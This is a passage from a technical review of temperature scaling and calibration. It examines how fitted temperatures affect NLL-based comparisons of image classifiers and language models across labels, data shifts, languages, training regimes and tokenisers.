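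| Network | NLL, no scaling | NLL, T from majority labels | NLL, T from all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.692 | 0.363 (T = 2.03) | 0.293 (T = 3.18) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.678 | 0.346 (T = 2.04) | 0.278 (T = 3.07) |

For both networks, the majority labels gave about four-fifths of the possible improvement. The vision transformer was slightly better in every column, so the choice of labels didn't affect the ranking.

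Fitting a temperature does not require dozens of answers per image, which are expensive to collect. Tao and colleagues used one randomly chosen answer per image and got a temperature of 3.17 for the ResNet-50, almost the same as with all the answers. Randomly chosen answers have the right distribution on average because they preserve the disagreement that majority labels remove.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested whether this problem grows with model size. The study used three ResNets on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each half of ChaosNLI, nine configurations in all. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its halves, ChaosNLI-S and ChaosNLI-M, come from the data sets SNLI and MNLI.

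Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the human answers, then compared their Brier scores against the human answers. The second temperature was higher and gave a better score in all nine configurations. For the ResNets the gap was tiny, rising from 0.002 for ResNet-18 to 0.003 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It was much larger for the language models, which appear here from smallest to largest:

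| Data and model | Accuracy | Brier, T from single labels | Brier, T from human answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI-S, DistilBERT | 75% | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| ChaosNLI-S, BERT-base | 71% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| ChaosNLI-S, BERT-large | 53% | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI-M, DistilBERT | 50% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| ChaosNLI-M, BERT-base | 53% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
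| ChaosNLI-M, BERT-large | 52% | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.074 |

The gap grew with model size on ChaosNLI-S and shrank on ChaosNLI-M. Dogah considers the ChaosNLI-M result inconclusive because all three models had low accuracy there. But BERT-large was no more accurate on ChaosNLI-S, so the same objection applies to the result that supports a trend. The gaps of BERT-base and BERT-large on ChaosNLI-S also differed by only 0.003, which is less than the standard deviation of BERT-large's gap over three training runs (0.007).

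The models had only 11 to 44 million parameters for images and 66 to 340 million for language, and Dogah makes no claim about larger ones. The two temperatures were also fitted on different examples and with different losses (NLL for the single labels and the Brier score for the human answers), so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. The study gives good evidence that single labels lead to temperatures that are too low for ambiguous tasks, but only weak evidence that the problem grows with model size.

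The choice of temperature did not change any of the language rankings, but it did change the size of one gap between models. On ChaosNLI-M, BERT-large's advantage over DistilBERT was 0.070 with temperatures fitted to single labels and 0.011 with temperatures fitted to human answers. Most of the apparent benefit of size therefore came from the single-label temperatures, which were unsuitable.

### Temperatures carried over to new data

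A temperature fitted on data from one source may not suit data from another. Ovadia and colleagues showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate changes in the data, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

The large and small cat and dog networks, with optimal temperatures of 3.14 and 1 on ordinary photographs, show what this can do to a comparison. Suppose that on photographs from a worse camera their logits are as large as before, but their accuracies fall from 90% to 70% and from 80% to 65%. The NLLs on the new photographs are:

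| Network | T = 1 | T from the old photographs | T refitted on the new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.073 | 0.765 | 0.611 (T = 8.15) |
| Small | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.647 (T = 2.24) |

The old temperatures remove most of the large network's excess loss, but its loss is still higher than the small network's. With refitted temperatures, the large network has the lower loss. Even a temperature of 3.7 instead of 3.14 would have given it a lower loss than the unscaled small network.

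Such a reversal can happen but need not be typical. Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images and found that, in most families of image models, larger models stayed better calibrated than smaller ones on corrupted images.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier for satellite and aerial images on top of each encoder and fitted its temperature on 400 clean images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur to the test images. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Scaling did improve NLL slightly, even under the heaviest cloud.

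The ranking of the encoders changed too. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no association. Between clean images and the middle level of cloud, it was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, though the same decline appeared for all three kinds of corruption. The encoders differ in design and training as well as size, so the results don't show whether corruption affects large ones more.

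*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests temperature scaling with 15 encoders on images of blood cells from different laboratories and scanners. On new sources, the average ECE was 0.348 without scaling, 0.315 with the temperature fitted on the original source, and 0.070 with a refitted temperature. The original temperatures had little effect because the classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated on the original source, so the fitted values were close to 1.

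A temperature fitted on one dataset can even do harm on another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays were below 1. On a second collection, they improved ECE marginally at best and raised confidence in wrong predictions for all four combinations of model and disease. NLL can get worse in such a case even if ECE improves slightly.

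### Temperatures across tasks and languages

In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested whether temperatures fitted in English work in other languages. Their benchmark is for typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each answer on a list. They also tested the ordinary Qwen language models on which some of these are based. For each model, they fitted one temperature per task on English examples and applied it in twelve languages, including English.

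One task, MASSIVE, is to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 types. The other, XNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the results for two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, with the range of ECE over the twelve languages:

| Task and model | English T | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, 9B | 0.68 | 0.124 to 0.254 | 0.027 to 0.087 |
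| MASSIVE, 27B | 0.65 | 0.132 to 0.199 | 0.029 to 0.088 |
| XNLI, 9B | 0.22 | 0.059 to 0.329 | 0.035 to 0.283 |
| XNLI, 27B | 1.24 | 0.134 to 0.347 | 0.116 to 0.299 |

The temperatures fitted on English worked fairly well in all twelve languages on MASSIVE but left large errors in some languages on XNLI. Whether a temperature transfers therefore depends on the task as well as the language.

A general effect of size is also hard to state from these temperatures. The two models needed almost the same temperature on MASSIVE, but on XNLI the smaller one was strongly underconfident and the larger one overconfident. The models also come from different Qwen generations. Šuppa and Kopčan calculated the probabilities from each answer's average log-likelihood per token, and this averaging affects the scale. A model's temperature has to be fitted again for a new task because it cannot be inferred from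 the model's size or its temperature on another task.

Poor transfer also affects decisions based on a confidence threshold. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted temperatures in English and then chose, for each of six typed decision models, a threshold above which about 5% of answers would be wrong. On XNLI, the error rate above the threshold was 2.3% to 5.1% in English but 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French. On MASSIVE, the error rate mostly stayed near 5%, but fewer answers passed the threshold.

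### Corrections with more parameters

A more flexible correction can remove errors that one temperature leaves behind, but it needs more labelled examples and may change the predicted class.

| Correction for K classes | Fitted parameters | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 | No |
| One temperature per input, from four features of the logits | 5 | No |
| One temperature per class | K | Yes |
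| Matrix scaling | K² + K | Yes |

Using a separate temperature for each class can change the model's prediction. For example, if the logits for cat and dog are 2 and 1.5, temperatures of 2 for cat and 1 for dog change them to 1 and 1.5, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. Accuracy therefore has to be measured again after scaling. Matrix scaling also needs strong regularisation of the kind that did well in *CalArena*.

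A more flexible method doesn't help if it is fitted to unsuitable labels. Tao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each input using majority labels. In all eight combinations of network and data set, ECE against the human answers was no better than with a single temperature. Matrix scaling fitted to majority labels gave a worse ECE than a single temperature for both CIFAR-10H networks. When fitted to all the human answers instead, matrix scaling lowered the ResNet-50's NLL from 0.293 to 0.271 and the vision transformer's from 0.278 to 0.255. These fits used 5,000 images to estimate 110 parameters.

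When temperature scaling fails, adding one parameter is sometimes enough. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked language models to rate texts on qualities such as politeness and estimated each model's confidence that its rating was close to the human one. If that confidence is 0.70 but only 30% of the ratings are close, no temperature can bring it below 0.50. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to the logit as well as rescaling it.

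With 1,000 labelled examples per data set, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of one confidence measure for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.194 to 0.032, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.183. Wang and colleagues still prefer temperature scaling, because Platt scaling gave nearly the same confidence to every rating. But Platt scaling also had the better Brier score (0.211 against 0.250), so it improved the probabilities overall on these data.

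Input-dependent temperatures don't by themselves keep a model calibrated when the data changes. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. If the change in the data affects all nodes alike, a separate correction for each node, fitted on the original data, errs in the same direction as a single temperature. Separate corrections can help only if the change affects some nodes more than others.

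Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's local correction uses the content of the input as well as the model's confidence. It reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated ones. But the correction is itself an additional model and can add information that the original outputs lack, so when models are compared, a lower loss may reflect the correction more than the network.

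Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in hospital equipment, location, population or image type. Methods designed for such changes were not necessarily better than simpler ones. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the held-out set helped most. Better calibration on the new data often came with worse calibration on the original data.

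For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results on new data by calibrating each network before averaging, without the unrelated images. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that calibrating the networks separately can make an ensemble underconfident on familiar data. That bias is probably useful on new data, where networks tend to be overconfident. These methods are sensible precautions for a user who has no labels from the new source, but they don't give the optimal temperature for either data set, so they are unsuitable for measuring calibrated NLL.

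### When a ranking is unresolved

Two models may change order when a richer, well-regularised remapping replaces the single temperature and is fitted to both on the same held-out examples. In that case, temperature-scaled NLL still shows which model is better for a user who fits only a temperature, but it is unresolved which model's outputs contain more information about the labels, and the paper should report both orders. The same applies if the confidence interval for the difference between the models includes zero under either correction.

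When people disagree about the labels, a ranking of models based on majority labels applies only to predicting the majority label. If individual answers are available, even one per example, the researcher can refit both models' temperatures to them and measure the losses again. Otherwise, the ranking for predicting individual answers remains uncertain, especially when the models' losses are close.

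A small labelled sample of the new data is usually enough to refit one temperature. The loss at the old and new temperatures can then be measured on a separate labelled sample. In the example with the worse camera, the large network is better if the user can refit the temperatures; otherwise the small network is better. Without labels from the new source, the order of the models there is unknown, even if it was clear on the original data. If the order differs between languages or hospitals, a single overall ranking depends on how many examples come from each, so the results for each group should be reported separately.

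## Whether the rule applies to language models

Predicting the next token is classification over a vocabulary, so a language model with badly scaled logits can lose a comparison for the same reason an image classifier can. But published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as its size grows, usually use the loss at T = 1. How much this matters depends on how far the optimal temperatures are from 1, which depends mainly on how the developers trained the models.

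### Models trained in a single pass

Language models are first pretrained on a large collection of text, usually so large that most passages appear only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so its loss before the update is a fair estimate of the loss on other text from the same source. Suppose all the logits were 10% too large for new text. Shrinking them would lower the expected loss on the next batch, so the training steps would, on average, shrink them. This would stop only when the slope of the expected NLL at β = 1 was about zero, which is the condition for an optimal temperature of 1.

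The argument fails for repeated text, on which a language model can become overconfident just as the image classifiers did.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much fitting a temperature reduces the loss of 45 pretrained models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. To reduce overlap with the training data, they tested on 96 passages from a web collection of August 2026. They fitted each model's temperature on half of the passages, measured the change in loss on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also tried vector scaling, with penalties against overfitting and more passages for the fit. The gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text; the models' losses were roughly 600 to 1,500 in the same unit.

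| Models | Parameters | Largest gain from a temperature | Vector scaling, smallest model | Vector scaling, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 0.41 | 2.19 | 0.78 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7M to 1.3B | 0.05 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191M to 1.3B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 30B | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
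| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 0.04 | 2.97 | 0.86 |

Temperature scaling reduced loss the most for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, by about 0.04%, or 0.0013 nats per token. By comparison, it reduced the loss of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 by 0.454 nats per image. The gains showed no common trend with model size. Adding 92 more passages to the fit hardly changed them, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain why they were so small.

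Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report the gains instead of the temperatures, but we can roughly convert between them using the quadratic approximation to the loss near its minimum. If the average variance of the logits under the model's probabilities is at least 1, a gain of 0.0013 nats means the best β is within about 5% of 1.

Vector scaling produced larger gains than a single temperature, especially for small models, so a single temperature leaves some miscalibration uncorrected. These gains are only a lower bound on calibration error, because a more flexible remapping might produce larger ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also trained their own models on single bytes, where the vocabulary has only 256 entries and a small neural network can serve as the remapping. For single models, the gain from this network fell from 8.7 thousandths of a bit per byte at the smallest size to less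 than 0.4 thousandths at the largest.

Top-class calibration was also good. The ECE was 0.004 to 0.016 for the Pythia models and 0.006 to 0.013 for the Qwen models. The largest Qwen2.5 model was slightly better calibrated than the smallest, with an ECE 0.008 lower (95% interval 0.004 to 0.009). The ECE showed no clear change from 14 to 72 billion parameters.

### What this means for scaling laws

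No scaling law refitted at each model's optimal temperature seems to have appeared in print. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted their own laws to raw loss, using the form

L(N) = E + A·N^(−η)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, E is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, and A and η are fitted constants. For Pythia, η was 0.191. Their temperature gains make it possible to estimate what refitting would do. For the largest Pythia model, a fitted temperature lowers L − E by about 0.1%. The models cover an 840-fold range of sizes, so a shift of 0.1% at one end would change η by less than 0.001.

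Temperature scaling also leaves rankings within a family unchanged. The two neighbouring sizes of Delphi that are closest in loss differ by about 0.017 bits per byte, roughly 400 times the largest gain from temperature scaling on any Delphi model. Even the gains from vector scaling are far too small to reverse their order.

Raw loss is therefore an adequate measure for pretrained models like these on ordinary web text. It may not be adequate for other text or for a narrow task, because the average over all tokens barely reflects the few places where the next token is the letter of an exam answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which covers multiple-choice questions, among the studies that found pretrained models well calibrated. But the Qwen models that Šuppa and Kopčan tested needed temperatures of 0.22 and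 1.24 on one English task, and Kumaran and colleagues chose a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma.

Good calibration can extend to whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), pretrained models were "remarkably calibrated" on the meaning of their answers to open questions, although they were trained only to predict single tokens. The paper explains this with a general link between calibration and loss. If a simple change to the outputs could lower the loss, training would probably have found it already. The evidence comes from four data sets and concerns confidence measured by sampling answers, not confidence stated in words.

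### Repeated passes over limited text

Developers who run short of good text can train on the same text several times. A few repetitions do little harm. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that validation loss fell throughout training with four repetitions, but models trained mostly on ordinary next-token prediction clearly overfitted with 128. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer epochs.

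This pattern resembles the one in the image experiments, where growing overconfidence made raw NLL worse while accuracy improved. It also means two models of different sizes, trained for the same number of epochs, can be at different stages of overfitting. A comparison at T = 1 could then favour the smaller model merely because it is less overconfident.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest sign that the loss can be misleading. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions during training. Accuracy kept improving after validation loss started to rise. The average NLL of the correct options rose, but that of the wrong options rose more, so the gap between them widened. Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model too confident on some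 passages, which raises the loss, while the model keeps getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The widening gap is weaker evidence than the accuracy. If two options are single tokens at the same position, the difference between their NLLs is β times the difference between their logits. Doubling all the logits doubles the gap without adding information. Growing overconfidence alone would therefore widen the gap, but it could not change which option scores higher.

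A direct test would be to fit a temperature to the model after each epoch. Suppose raw NLL is 3.40 at epoch 10, where the optimal temperature is 1, and 3.90 at epoch 40. If calibrated NLL at epoch 40 is 3.35, overconfidence accounts for the whole rise, and the later model is better once calibrated. If it is 3.70, overconfidence accounts for 0.20 nats of the rise, and temperature scaling can't remove the other 0.30. Ni and colleagues call overconfidence a "plausible explanation" and support it with the losses on answer options, not with fitted temperatures, so either case is still possible.

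Some of the harm from overfitting probably goes beyond miscalibration. When Ni and colleagues trained ordinary language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs, the larger models overfit more and had worse benchmark scores. A wrong temperature can't lower accuracy when the model chooses between single tokens, and its effect should be limited for longer options, so calibration alone doesn't seem to explain the smaller model's advantage.

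Averaging the logits of several models reduced the late rise in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, at the same training cost. They explain the effect with a simplified model that has a squared-error loss and as many parameters as training examples. For E members, the ensemble's loss is

loss = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

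where C_self is the expected squared error of one member and C_cross is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. Late in training only C_self keeps growing, so the growing part of the loss shrinks as 1/E.

In a language model, however, averaging logits also lowers confidence where the members disagree, much as averaging probabilities does for image classifiers. The improvement can therefore come from cancelled errors, lower confidence, or both. Fitting a temperature to the single models and to the ensemble would separate the two effects.

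The distinction matters for scaling laws that cover repeated data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits such a law to 24,000 training runs of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. In every setting, validation loss rose after enough epochs. The law adds five parameters to a standard scaling law, partly to predict when overfitting peaks for a given model size and amount of text. If growing overconfidence causes part of the rise, the law combines the effects of temperature and lost information, and calibration could change the best model size or number of epochs. The single-pass results don't settle this, because they come from models trained with far less repetition.

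### Training on a model's own answers

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller data set, so it can also produce overconfidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies an extreme form, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. The paper distinguishes the overall level of confidence, which a temperature can correct, from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These two properties can change independently. The second is measured by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

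One remedy in the study was focal loss, which gives less weight during training to examples on which the model is already confident. It raised this chance from 0.699 to 0.750 after recalibration. With an outdated temperature, its ECE was 0.147, but refitting the temperature without labels lowered it to 0.094, close to the 0.090 of standard training. Someone who looked only at ECE with the old temperature would have rejected the better method. The paper recommends one new temperature for each round of training. It also recommends fitting each self-generated answer only once, which is consistent with the argument that repetition causes overconfidence.

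*EpiCaR* (2026) fits one temperature for each model family and data set, using 500 held-out examples, to separate the quality of confidence scores from overconfidence. If a family contains several sizes, the shared temperature may suit one size better than another, which can be a problem when comparing them.

### Chat models

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant by further training it on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the goal of training by rewarding answers that people are likely to prefer. Giving a preferred answer a higher probability than its frequency in human text can increase the reward, so the optimal temperature need not be near 1. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) described token-level calibration as often much worse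 after RLHF.

In August 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argued that a fitted temperature is specific to its data set. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They applied one temperature from a different domain, the general instructions of the Alpaca data set, and another from questions like those in the test. The table gives the ECE:

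| Model | No scaling | T from another domain | T from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature from another domain worsened calibration for two models and improved it for the other two. Only OLMo-2 was calibrated about as well as with a temperature from similar questions. The change from general instructions to answer letters is large, so temperatures may transfer better between two sets of exam questions. Still, the results are a good reason not to describe a chat model by a single optimal temperature.

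Jin and colleagues conclude that training should make a model calibrated on many data sets at once. Their method adjusts the weights to make predictions less concentrated. It lowered the Llama model's ECE to 0.105 on the unfamiliar questions, but it also lowered that model's accuracy by 2.35 percentage points and Mistral's from 59.8% to 51.6%. The method may help a user who can't collect labels for every task. It doesn't replace temperature scaling in a comparison of existing models, because it changes the models.

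The rule itself survives the argument of Jin and colleagues, since it always refers to the optimal temperature on the data of interest.

The four models are too similar in size to show whether larger chat models need different temperatures. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides some evidence by comparing pretrained models with their chat versions. Chat training raised the NLL on human-written text and made the models' own text less varied. Both effects were stronger for larger models in the Qwen2.5 family, but the pattern was not consistent in other families. Where it holds, comparing chat models at T = 1 puts the larger ones at a disadvantage, and only refitting the temperatures would show how much of that disadvantage comes from the scale of the logits.

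### Comparing the confidence of small and large models

Calibration can also make individual predictions comparable between models. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, used this in January 2026 to decide when a cheap small model is good enough and when a question should go to a large one. Their method has four steps:

1. Calibrate both models on held-out examples.
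2. Sort the examples into bins by the small model's confidence.
3. In each bin, subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's.
4. Keep the small model's answer on new inputs that fall into the bins with the smallest differences, and send all other inputs to the large model.

This works only if a confidence of 0.8 means about the same thing for both models. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the test ECE of one large classifier from 0.262 to 0.030. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, calibration lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 0.183 to 0.090.

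For the language tasks, Hao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the average logit of the answer's tokens. The results therefore support calibrating before comparing confidences, but they don't test whether one temperature is enough for a language model. If the two models' average confidences in a bin differ by 0.05, the remaining calibration error (an ECE of 0.090) could account for the whole difference.

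### Entropy calibration and generated text

Next-token calibration describes a model's predictions on human-written text. When a model generates text, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Cao and colleagues studied a different property for this case, called entropy calibration. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy per token of the text it generates equals its average NLL per token on human text. Generated text becomes incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

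The experiments used pretrained models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The NLL on the human continuations stayed steady or fell slightly over a passage, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising, so the gap between the two grew with length.

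Cao and colleagues fitted power laws to the gap as a function of model size and found exponents of around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and around −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have a gap about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. Newer families improved somewhat faster than older ones, but the reason is unclear because the developers of most of them have not published their training data.

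A simple model of rare words predicts similar exponents. It assumes that a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that occurred only once in its training data. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. The exponent is close to 0 for prose, where α is close to 1, and about −0.33 for code, where α is about 1.5. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three data sets are too few to confirm the relationship.

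These results are consistent with the small gains that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated for the next token of human text and still drift when it conditions on its own output, because small errors accumulate. Next-token calibration is the relevant property for comparing NLL on human text.

### The fitted temperature and the user's setting

The temperature that chatbot users set by hand may not be the one that gives the lowest NLL. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature of pretrained models from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8. Entropy fell, which reduced the drift, but the NLL on human text rose. The setting that removed the entropy gap was similar for small and large models. A temperature below 1 that works well for generating text can therefore be wrong for measuring a model's loss, so the provider's recommended setting should not influence a comparison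 of NLL.

Applying a temperature to each token also gives a different distribution from applying it to whole texts. Suppose that a model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A only one continuation is possible, and after B there are 100 equally likely ones. Applying T = 0.5 to each token leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Applying it to whole texts means squaring the probability of each text and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The text with A starts at 0.5 and each text with B at 0.005, so the text with A ends up with a probability of 0.99.

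In theory, a temperature applied to complete texts could correct the entropy without raising the NLL, but computing it would require a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues proved that an approximation can also do this if a second model can predict the entropy of each possible continuation. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token and every step.

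### Matching the tokeniser, text and context

Temperature is often a smaller problem for language models than the way researchers measure the loss. Each family has its own tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and an NLL per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose that two models process a text of 1,000 bytes:

| Model | Tokens | NLL per token | Total NLL | NLL per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
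| A | 250 | 2.40 | 600 | 0.60 |
| B | 200 | 2.90 | 580 | 0.58 |

Model A has a lower loss per token than model B, but B gives the text a higher probability, so loss per token ranks them in the wrong order. Perplexity per token has the same problem. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) report bits per byte for this reason in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*.

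The models also have to predict the same text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave every model the same 96 passages but limited each to 1,024 tokens per passage. Because the tokenisers differ, the Pythia models predicted 432,878 bytes and the Qwen models 429,055. This hardly affects comparisons within a family, but if two families have nearly equal losses, it would be safer to cut the text at the same byte. Text that only one of the models was trained on would distort the comparison much more, and a fitted temperature would not correct it.

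A model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text, so two models with the same tokeniser and test set can have different losses because one receives 500 tokens before each prediction and the other 5,000. To measure the effect of size, researchers should give both models the same context. If they also want to measure the ability to use a long context, they can let each model use its full length, but the difference in loss then no longer isolates the effect of size.

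Finally, the reported loss has to be the same quantity for all the models compared. Ni and colleagues warn that the usual loss of a diffusion language model is only an upper bound on its NLL, so its perplexity is not directly comparable with that of a left-to-right model.
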